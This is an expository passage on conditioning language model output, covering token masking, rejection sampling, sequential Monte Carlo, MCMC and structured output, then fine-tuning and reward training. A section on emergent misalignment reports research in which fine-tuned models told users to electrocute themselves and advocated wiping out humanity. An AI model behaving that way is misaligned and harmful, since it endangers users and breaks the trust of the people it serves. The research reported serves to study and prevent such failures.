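where c(context, v) is the continuation probability after adding token v. The denominator is the same for every v, so the program multiplies each token's probability by its continuation probability and rescales.

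Suppose text from the counted model of cats and dogs must end in "ran". After "the", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The probability that the text will end in "ran" is 1/3 after "the cat" and 1 after "the dog". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", so the program should write "cat" with probability 0.75 and "dog" with probability 0.25. The rule about the last word therefore changes the right probabilities for the second word.

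Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the recursion that links these quantities:

c(context) = Σ_v Q(v | context) × c(context, v)

For a finished text, c is 1 if the text meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't. For an unfinished text, c is an average over what might follow, so calculating it exactly means working backwards from all the possible endings.

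### Fixed beginnings and fixed endings

A rule that fixes how a text begins does not require this calculation. The program writes the required opening and lets the model continue. Every continuation then meets the rule, so c is 1 for every token. An ordinary prompt works this way.

Making a text end with particular words is much harder. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that must end with "dog". To find the probability of a first word given that ending, a program has to add up the probabilities of all sentences that start with that word and end with "dog". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 free positions, there are about 10^94 candidates. Filling a gap in the middle of a text is equally hard, because the words after the gap are a fixed ending.

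A program can estimate a continuation probability by having the model finish the text many times and counting the successes. A thousand attempts would measure a value of 0.3 to within about 0.03. But the program would need such an estimate for every plausible token at every step. Also, if the true value is one in a billion, a thousand attempts will almost certainly contain no successes.

### A logic formula inside a language model

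Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that there is probably no efficient exact method that works for every model. Their proof turns a logic formula into a language model.

For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", the model first writes three random bits, one for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If these values make the formula true, the model then writes the end-of-text token. Otherwise, it writes one of two extra symbols, chosen at random, before that token. Each next-token probability is easy to compute because checking a formula for given values takes very little computation.

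Now impose the rule that the text must have exactly four tokens, including the end marker. The texts that meet this rule are exactly those whose bits make the formula true. Four of the eight combinations do, so Q(C) is 4/8. In general, with m letters,

Q(C) = (number of combinations that make the formula true) / 2^m

Anyone who could compute Q(C) exactly could therefore count a formula's solutions. A problem is *#P-hard* if solving it efficiently would let us solve every counting problem of this kind efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. With 100 letters, there are about 10^30 combinations to check.

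The same model can be used to prove that finding the most probable text is *NP-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true at all. A combination that makes the formula true gives one text with probability 1/2^m, while one that makes it false gives two texts with half that probability each, because of the random extra symbol. If the formula has any solution, the most probable text therefore contains one. The problem is still NP-hard when the rule is only a list of allowed tokens for each position, or a required number of syllables.

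The model in the proof gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot do, but the proof still works if those zeros are replaced with small enough positive numbers. The total error in Q(C) then stays below the contribution of a single solution, so rounding still recovers the count.

These are worst-case results. The proof builds a special model for each formula, and a model trained on ordinary text may be much easier to condition on the rules people care about. Pachet and Roy suggest that the results help explain why language models often miss a requested metre by one syllable. But a chat system doesn't normally attempt exact conditioning, so it could miss by a syllable even if exact conditioning were easy.

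Some combinations of model and rule are tractable. In a model where each word depends only on the previous one, c depends only on the latest word and the number of words left. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a 20-word sentence, a program can fill in the whole table for "ends in dog" in seconds, using about two billion multiplications. The same approach works for any rule that a *finite automaton* can check. A finite automaton reads a text from left to right and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in. The program runs the model and the automaton together and keeps one table entry for each pair of model state and automaton state.

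A transformer has no comparable summary of its context. Its next prediction can depend on every earlier token, so two partial texts in the same automaton state can have very different continuation probabilities. Programs therefore have to use approximations for transformers.

### Token masking

The standard approximation is *token masking*. At each step, a program finds the tokens after which the text could still be completed correctly, sets the logits of all others to minus infinity and samples from the allowed tokens. This replaces every nonzero continuation probability in the exact rule with 1, so masking is exact only when all the allowed tokens at a step have equal continuation probabilities.

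*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the distortion with strings of five bits. The model chooses every bit at random, so each of the 32 strings has a probability of 1/32. The rule permits 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. With masking, the first bit is still 0 half of the time, since both bits can lead to a permitted string. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros.

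| | Correct probability | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/17 | 1/32 |

Masking makes 00000 sixteen times as probable as any other permitted string, although the model assigns them all the same probability. A first bit of 0 leads to a permitted string only one time in 16, but masking does not lower the probability of that bit to account for this.

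Masking can also force a model to continue a text that it would almost never have written. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) consider a rule that no word may have more than five characters. A model might write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The mask then forces the word to end there, and the model has to continue the sentence from "mortg".

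### Drawing whole texts until one passes

*Rejection sampling* avoids the distortion. The model generates a complete text, a checker tests it against the rule, and the process repeats until a text passes. That text is an exact sample from the target distribution, and the checker can be any program.

The average number of attempts is 1/Q(C). If one output in 1,000 passes, the program needs 1,000 attempts on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 attempts will not be enough. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model with 8 billion weights to generate test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 samples matched the required grammar. At that rate, 100 valid files would take about 25,000 samples.

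Few methods improve on rejection sampling when a model usually follows the rule. The other methods below are meant to approach its accuracy with less computation when valid outputs are rare.

### Copying the promising texts

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) generates several texts in parallel. After each token, the program weights every partial text, then draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so it copies promising texts and drops poor ones. If the program picks tokens by masking, the right weight is Z, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens before the mask removed the rest.

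With the five-bit strings, half of the texts initially start with 0. At each later step, the mask removes one of the two possible bits for these texts, so their weight is 1/2, while texts that start with 1 have a weight of 1. With many texts, the share that starts with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and then 1/17, the correct value. With only one text, there is nothing to copy or drop, so SMC gives the same result as masking.

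Finding the allowed tokens can be the slow part. For a grammar, a program can compute many of the masks in advance, but for an arbitrary checker it may have to test more than 100,000 tokens at each step. Lipkin and colleagues' *adaptive weighted rejection sampling* tests far fewer. The program draws a token from the model and checks only that one. If it fails, the program removes it from the vocabulary for that step and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

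Removing failed tokens matters when the model strongly prefers a forbidden one. If a forbidden token has a probability of 0.99 and an allowed token has the other 0.01, finding the allowed token takes 100 draws on average without removal and at most two with it. With removal, the program needs many draws only if many forbidden tokens each have about as much probability as all the allowed tokens together. In most steps of one test, it checked two or three tokens.

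SMC still needs Z, which the program can't add up without checking every token. It therefore draws until it finds a second allowed token and uses the estimate

Z ≈ (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections)

In the five-bit example, the true Z after a first 0 is 1/2. The estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1/4 half the time, so it averages 1/2. Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate always averages to the true Z, which is enough for SMC to approach the target as the number of texts grows.

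On a task where texts had to match complicated patterns, testing the full vocabulary took 6.91 seconds per text, while the adaptive method took 0.13 seconds. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.8 and 99.3 percent respectively.

Weights based on Z reflect only the next token. Zhao and colleagues instead train *twist functions* to estimate the continuation probability, so that SMC can favor partial texts that are likely to satisfy the rule when finished. Twist functions work with graded scores, such as how positive a review is, as well as with yes-or-no rules. The final weights correct for inaccurate twist functions, but the program then needs more texts to get close to the target.

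### Revising a finished text

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) starts with one valid text and repeatedly proposes changes to it. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' version, the program keeps the beginning of the current text up to some point and rewrites the rest with masking, so every proposal is valid. It then accepts the new text w′ in place of the old text w with probability

min(1, [Q(w′) × q(w | w′)] / [Q(w) × q(w′ | w)])

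where q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. The unknown total Q(C) would appear in both halves of the fraction, so it cancels out.

Suppose the program always rewrites the five-bit string from the start. Masking proposes 00000 sixteen times as often as any other string, so under the formula the program accepts a move to 00000 from another string only one time in 16, and it always accepts a move away from 00000. The probability of 00000 starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.069 after five. After ten steps it is 0.059, which is 1/17 to three decimal places.

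On tasks such as writing short logical formulas, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that ten steps reduced their measure of divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking. The reduction depended on how they chose the point to rewrite from, and rewriting from the start worked best. They also tested the method on *fuzzing*, in which a program mutates test files to find bugs in other software. An hour of fuzzing ran 28.3 percent of SQLite's code branches when it started from 100 SQLite files written with masking, and 33.7 percent when it started from files written with the best MCMC version.

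The versions that came closest to the target distribution did not reach the most branches, although the differences were small. Matching the target is useful only if the model's own probabilities favor outputs that suit the task. The experiments used one model and two target programs.

Ahmed and colleagues also start with a finished text, but theirs need not follow the rule. They use the model to score alternatives for each token, given the rest of the text. They then treat these choices as independent, which gives a simplified distribution that a program can condition on the rule exactly. They sample from the conditioned distribution and weight each sample by how probable it is under the real model.

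### Learning the correction in advance

SMC and MCMC require extra computation for every output. If a developer uses the same grammar many times, learning the continuation probabilities once can take less computation overall.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, train a simpler model, a hidden Markov model, to imitate the language model. Because it has a fixed number of hidden states, they can combine it with an automaton for the rule and compute the exact probability, under the simpler model, that a continuation will satisfy the rule. They use these probabilities to adjust the language model's next-token probabilities, and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to correct for the differences between the two models.

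Before generation, producing two million samples took about two hours on a graphics processor, and training the helper took up to three more. Generation then took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained sampling, depending on the helper's size, while masking took only 1.08 times as long. The automaton can also become very large. For SQL, the standard language for database queries, an automaton that reads text character by character needed 57,263 states if it could be in only one state at a time, and 7,999 if it could be in several at once.

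Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, is much simpler. A masking program already contains a parser, which tracks the current position in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks progress within the current word or symbol. After "(bv" in one of their grammars, for example, the lexer state narrows the possible operators to three. The researchers drew 1,000 unconstrained samples from a language model for each grammar and labelled each valid or invalid. They then trained a small predictor to estimate the chance that a text would be valid, given the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate.

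The mask still blocks forbidden tokens even if an inaccurate estimate distorts the probabilities. The next table shows results for Mistral-7B, averaged over 14 grammars for short formulas about strings of bits. ASAp, an earlier method by Park and colleagues (2024), records the dead ends in its previous samples and lowers the probability of reaching them again.

| Method | Average divergence from the target | Seconds per sample |
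|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was even faster than masking alone, probably because it avoided choices that force long completions. It came closer to the target than masking did on three of four SQL queries, but did worse on the fourth, the only one that had to combine two tables. ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one sample with the full SQL grammar.

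These divergences cover only the valid texts that appeared among 1,000 ordinary samples from the model, so they exclude any probability that a method wrongly gives to other valid texts. The approach also depends on the model meeting the rule fairly often without help. If only one output in 1,000 were valid, the training data would contain about one valid example.

### Models that fill in many positions at once

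*Diffusion language models* start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. In each round, they predict a token for every blank and keep some of the predictions. Because the model predicts each position independently within a round, it can break a rule in a new way. If a two-character number may be "1." or ".1", the model can produce "..", even though each character is allowed in its own position.

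The same independence makes exact conditioning possible within a round. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) combine the separate predictions with an automaton for the rule, then sample all positions together from the correct conditional distribution for that round. On BFCL-Live, a test of calling software functions, this raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when it always took the most probable tokens, and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent with random sampling. Generation took less than 5 percent longer.

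Conditioning each round exactly on the rule doesn't make the whole process exact, because the tokens kept in one round affect the predictions in the next. Sampling from the model's complete distribution under the rule is still intractable.

### Structured output in practice

Developers mostly use these methods for *structured output*, text in a fixed format that other software reads. According to Dang and colleagues, masking is the common method in production, including in OpenAI's programming interface.

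Masking guarantees a valid output only if the text ends before the token limit. A program that writes JSON can keep opening brackets, each of which could still be closed later, until it reaches that limit. Dang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 function-call requests with a limit of 128 tokens. With SMC running four texts at a time, masking produced valid JSON in 95.3 percent of cases. When the researchers changed the mask to allow only tokens from which the text could still finish within the limit, every output was valid, and generation was hardly slower than with ordinary masking.

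A function call can be in the correct format and still be wrong. With 16 texts at a time, the model called the right function with the right arguments in 69.7 percent of cases under masking and 71.6 percent with the best helper model. Every output produced with that helper model was in the correct format, so more than a quarter of those calls were wrong despite their format.

Lipkin and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in five tasks, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. The second column shows results for sampling only locally allowed tokens, the third for drawing ten complete texts and keeping the valid ones, and the last for combining adaptive weighted rejection with SMC on five texts. Most scores are proportions of correct outputs, but molecules are scored by how similar they are to drugs.

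| Task | No constraint | Allowed tokens only | Ten full samples, checked | Adaptive rejection with SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL query returns the right result | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| JSON matches its schema | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Formal description of a goal is right | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Molecule is drug-like | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Text matches a pattern | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

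For JSON and patterns, the score measures whether the output meets the rule, so these gains are weak evidence of better content. The JSON score stays below 1 partly because the checker could detect only some violations before the document was complete. SQL is a better test of content, because a query can be valid and still return the wrong rows. On SQL, the most elaborate method scored less than a point higher than checking ten full samples, a difference within the margin of error, and took about twice as long.

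The large gain on goal descriptions came with a stricter checker, which checked syntax and also simulated a plan to test whether the result fitted the description. A rule that tests more of an answer's meaning can correct more of the answer's errors.

Constraining the format raised accuracy on these tasks, where the required format was also the natural form of the answer. Newer and larger models probably make fewer formatting errors, so constraining their format would improve accuracy less.

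A badly chosen format could also lower accuracy. A format that allows only a single digit, for example, would leave DeepSeek-R1 no room to spell out a word before counting its letters. A format can also exclude honest answers. If a model would nearly always answer a birthday question with "I don't know" but the format requires a date, exact conditioning leaves only random guesses, which follow the target distribution but are almost always wrong. Adding a field for working and an "unknown" option would avoid both problems.

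### Rules without an exact checker

Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a constraint as a testable statement about the output. Their survey lists length, rhyme, toxicity and factuality as constraints. A program can check length exactly by counting tokens, but no program can test whether an arbitrary sentence is true or decide in every case whether a passage would help someone make a nerve agent.

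Every method in this section relies on a checker that accepts or rejects a finished text. If the checker makes mistakes, even perfect conditioning enforces the checker's verdicts instead of the rule. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are false, and a checker catches 90 percent of those but also rejects 5 percent of the true ones. Among the answers that pass, 1.2 percent are false, which is a large improvement but not a hard constraint. Each falsehood that the checker misses also becomes 16 percent more probable, because rescaling spreads the probability of the rejected answers over those that pass.

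Developers can replace an untestable rule with a narrower one that a program can test. Ahmed and colleagues did this for toxic language by banning a list of expressions. This made the output less toxic, but an insult that uses none of the listed expressions still passes the test. A legal research tool could similarly allow only citations that appear in a database of real court cases. This would prevent it from citing invented cases, but it could still cite a real one for something the court never said.

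## Changing the distribution by fine-tuning and reward training

Developers can also change the model's weights so that it follows a rule more often without a second program. Post-training does this in two main ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues likelihood training on a smaller corpus of chosen examples. *Reward training*, a form of reinforcement learning, samples responses from the model, scores them and makes high-scoring responses more probable.

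### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as the base model's training, but usually computes it only on the response. For instance, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) exclude everything before the response, including the user's message, from the loss in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model therefore learns to write responses like those in the corpus, but does not learn to imitate the users.

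Every fine-tuning example shows the model what to write, as in the base model's training. Harmful responses become less probable only because the chosen responses take up more of the total probability.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds negative examples. Each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Because the loss depends only on their relative probability, both can become less probable while a third response becomes more probable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues in which probability moved to unintended outputs in this way.

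### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of its answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Emergent misalignment is possible because the model uses the same weights for all subjects, and the loss on insecure code does not measure how training changes its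 answers on other subjects.

Training on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They paired the requests with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, and slightly more so with the subtle ones. It did not after training on correct answers. The wrong answers had the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect cannot simply be the loss of that training.

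The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight unwanted behaviors, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data, and measured each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

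A rise from 10 to 28 percent, for example, is a shift of 0.2. The table gives averages over all data sets and behaviors, along with the change in score on three tests of ability.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
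| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Training on the same prompts with good responses caused almost no shift, so the bad responses caused it. Some of Ministral's shift may be lost ability rather than misalignment. The two newest models changed least, but for Qwen3.8 this may be because the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and data set also had only one training run.

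Training these eight models on Betley's original insecure-code data had little effect. Their average misalignment rate on the original eight questions was zero, although discrimination increased.

### Competing explanations

One explanation, as in the persona selection model, is that training data is evidence about its author. Someone who provides insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious in other ways too, so training on such code makes that kind of author more probable in every context.

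Measurements of the networks' activations partly support this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a direction associated with toxic characters. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed it. Nadaf extracted similar directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, by giving the model identical responses after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a cautious one and taking the difference in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned responses from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

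However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the broad effect. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent when the code was framed as teaching material. This is the opposite of Betley's result, which had been the main evidence that the apparent intent of the code's author matters.

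*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simpler explanation that fine-tuning mostly changes answers to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. Test prompts closer to the center of the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data set. Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average when the researchers kept the content of the data but changed its format from advice to code, or from code to advice. When they prompted a model to be evil, distance made no difference, so they reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

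Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. In three of the four data sets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before fine-tuning help predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

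The two explanations can both be partly right. A representation of bad characters could produce the harmful text, while similarity to the training data determines which prompts activate it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such representations to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. A persona's presence in the text is therefore not enough. The format also matters, as Li and colleagues found.

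It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly quick reversals, but traced them largely to differences in response length. When the lengths matched, models could still become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### The optimum of reward training

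Reward training gives each response x a score r(x). The score can come from a program that checks the answer or from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a model that maximizes the average reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model Q:

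J(R) = E_R[r(x)] − β KL(R||Q)

R is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best R, define a new distribution by multiplying each probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescaling:

Q*(x) = Q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β[log Q*(x) − log Q(x) + log Z]. If we substitute this into J, the terms in log Q cancel:

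J(R) = β log Z − β KL(R||Q*)

The first term does not depend on R, and the second is zero only when R equals Q*, so Q* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it was already known in other fields.

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so a text that was possible under Q is still possible under Q*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because the optimum can't collapse onto a few texts. But it also means that a developer can't enforce a hard constraint with any finite reward.

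Suppose an unwanted behavior has a probability of 10 percent, and its reward is lower than that of every other response by a fixed gap. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(−gap/β). To bring its probability down to one in a million, the odds must fall from 1/9 to about 1/1,000,000, a factor of about 111,000. The natural logarithm of this factor is 11.6, so the gap must be 11.6β.

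| Probability at the optimum | Reward gap needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.4β |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7β |
| 1 in a million | 11.6β |
| 1 in a billion | 18.5β |
| 0 | infinite |

These gaps are easy to achieve in theory. In an experiment with strong penalties, *PrAg-PO* (2026) used β = 0.04, the original default of a common training library. At that value, if good responses score 1 and bad ones 0, the gap is 25β and the optimal probability of a bad response is about 1.5 in a trillion.

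Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and Q* as the posterior. If permitted texts have a reward of zero and forbidden texts a reward of minus infinity, Q* is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the rule. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution without changing the model, while reward training tries to fit the model's weights to it. A developer can therefore fail either by specifying the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly.

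### Where training departs from the optimum

Developers don't always use the penalty. The Allen Institute for AI left it out of the reward stage of Olmo 3, its open model family. Without it, the formula for Q* no longer applies, and the model stays close to its starting point only because training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

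When developers do include a penalty, their programs may compute its gradient wrongly. The programs estimate the penalty from samples and differentiate the estimate, which in general does not give the gradient of the true penalty. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), differentiating one common estimate leads to a different distribution from Q*, and differentiating another has no restraining effect.

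Reward training also has to sample a behavior before it can penalize it. Olmo 3's reward stage used about 105,000 prompts. If the model generated eight responses to each, there would be a 43 percent chance of never sampling a behavior that has a one-in-a-million probability of appearing in each response. Under the simplest training rule, the average update against a bad response is proportional to the response's current probability, so that probability falls more slowly as the response becomes rare, much as it does in likelihood training.

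The effect of reward training also depends on the prompts used. Suppose it cuts the probability of a behavior from 10 percent to one in a million on ordinary prompts, and the model applies the same reduction to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Twelve sentences in that prompt that each make the behavior 2.7 times as likely would raise the probability back to about 10 percent. Developers could lower it again by training on such prompts, but they would have to find them first.

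### Less variety

The formula for J(R) contains KL(R||Q*), the reverse divergence from the target, whereas supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward divergence. This difference matters only if the network can't represent Q* exactly. In that case, reward training may produce a narrow model that is nearly always right instead of a varied one that is right slightly less often.

For example, suppose the available models include A and B. A is right 90 percent of the time and has a divergence of 0.1 nats from the starting model. B is right 99 percent of the time but writes only one of many valid solutions, and its divergence is 3 nats. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, then J is 0.896 for A and 0.87 for B when β is 0.04. When β is 0.01, J is 0.899 for A and 0.96 for B, so training selects B, the narrower model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this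 effect in general for rewards of 0 and 1.

Even the exact optimum can lose variety when rewards differ slightly. With β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. A style that most raters mildly prefer can then displace nearly all others.

A larger β preserves more variety but limits what the model can learn. In *PrAg-PO*'s experiment, a strong penalty delayed the collapse of training but also lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found the same trade-off and reported that the penalty helps mainly when the starting model is already capable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse comes from maximizing the average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. Changing the direction of the divergence could help,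 but the forward divergence requires samples from Q*, which are hard to get. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains this problem and approximates the forward divergence within groups of sampled responses.

All this suggests that reward training is the main reason assistants are repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. They drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to reward training. The table shows the change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

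| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most, even though its likelihood objective is mass-covering. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million responses written by only two other models, and a model that fits such a narrow corpus well will produce similarly narrow outputs. The Instruct models, which started from the fine-tuned Think model, recovered some variety when they trained on responses from more sources. The direction of the divergence therefore explains little of the lost variety in Olmo 3. However, these results do not test the formula for Q*, because Olmo 3's reward stage used no KL penalty.

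Other models may lose variety at different stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in the earlier Olmo 2 fell at every stage, including reward training.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. But correct answers also showed 38 percent of the loss on a set of short programming problems and 83 percent of it on the instruction-following test IFEval. In creative writing, the post-trained models' stories beat the base model's in over 97 percent of comparisons, but 16 samples from a post-trained model contained the equivalent of 2.6 distinct stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

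### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The formula for Q* only reweights what the starting model could already write. Yue and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reward training works this way in practice too. They compared base models with versions rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The rewarded models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the rewarded models used, and the range of problems the rewarded models could solve often narrowed as training continued.

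Consider a test in which half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The first two columns give the chance of a correct answer in one attempt:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 61% |

Reward training tripled the accuracy here, but it also made the hard problems a tenth as likely to be solved in any one attempt. Olmo 3 shows the first part of this pattern, the gain in accuracy. On a test of school mathematics, its RL-Zero models were right on a single attempt 49 to 61 percent of the time. Within 16 attempts, every version, including the base model, nearly always found the right answer.

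Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, in which a model trains on the responses of a stronger one, can add new kinds of reasoning. Distillation is likelihood training on text the model would rarely have written itself.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents the opposing view that reward training can take a model beyond its base if a curriculum orders the tasks. This is mathematically possible. A softmax model gives every text some probability, so the base model can already produce every solution in principle, but training can change how many attempts it takes to find one. If each of four training stages makes a kind of solution a thousand times more probable, its probability can rise from one in a trillion to nearly one. No practical amount of sampling from the base model would have found such a solution, so for a user the ability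 is new.

Yue and colleagues' evidence is therefore strongest for training runs that reward answers the base model already sometimes finds. It does not set a limit for longer runs that build up from easier problems to harder ones. This matters for control because developers who test only the base model could miss an ability that emerges in stages during training.

### Training towards set frequencies

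A reward makes a kind of text more probable without specifying how probable it should be. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues' *generative distributional control* (2021) lets a developer set the frequency. The developer lists features of a text and the average that each should have. Among all distributions with those averages, the method aims for the one with the smallest divergence KL(R||Q) from the starting model, which has the form

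R(x) = Q(x) exp(λ₁ f₁(x) + λ₂ f₂(x) + …) / Z

where each f is a feature and each λ is a number chosen to produce the right average. For example, suppose 10 percent of a model's biographies are about women and the developer wants 50 percent. Multiplying the probability of each of those biographies by 9 and rescaling achieves this, so λ is ln 9, or 2.2. A reward for biographies of women, without a penalty, would push their share towards 100 percent.

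The method then trains the model with a forward divergence. Since nobody can sample from the target directly, the program samples texts from a model it can run and weights each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under that model. Korbak and colleagues describe the results as comparable to KL-penalized reward training. They take this as evidence that both methods work by matching a target distribution rather than maximizing reward.

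A method can build a hard constraint into the target distribution by giving forbidden texts zero weight. But the trained model may still break the rule occasionally, because a forward divergence only slightly penalizes putting a little probability on forbidden texts.

### Training under a grammar

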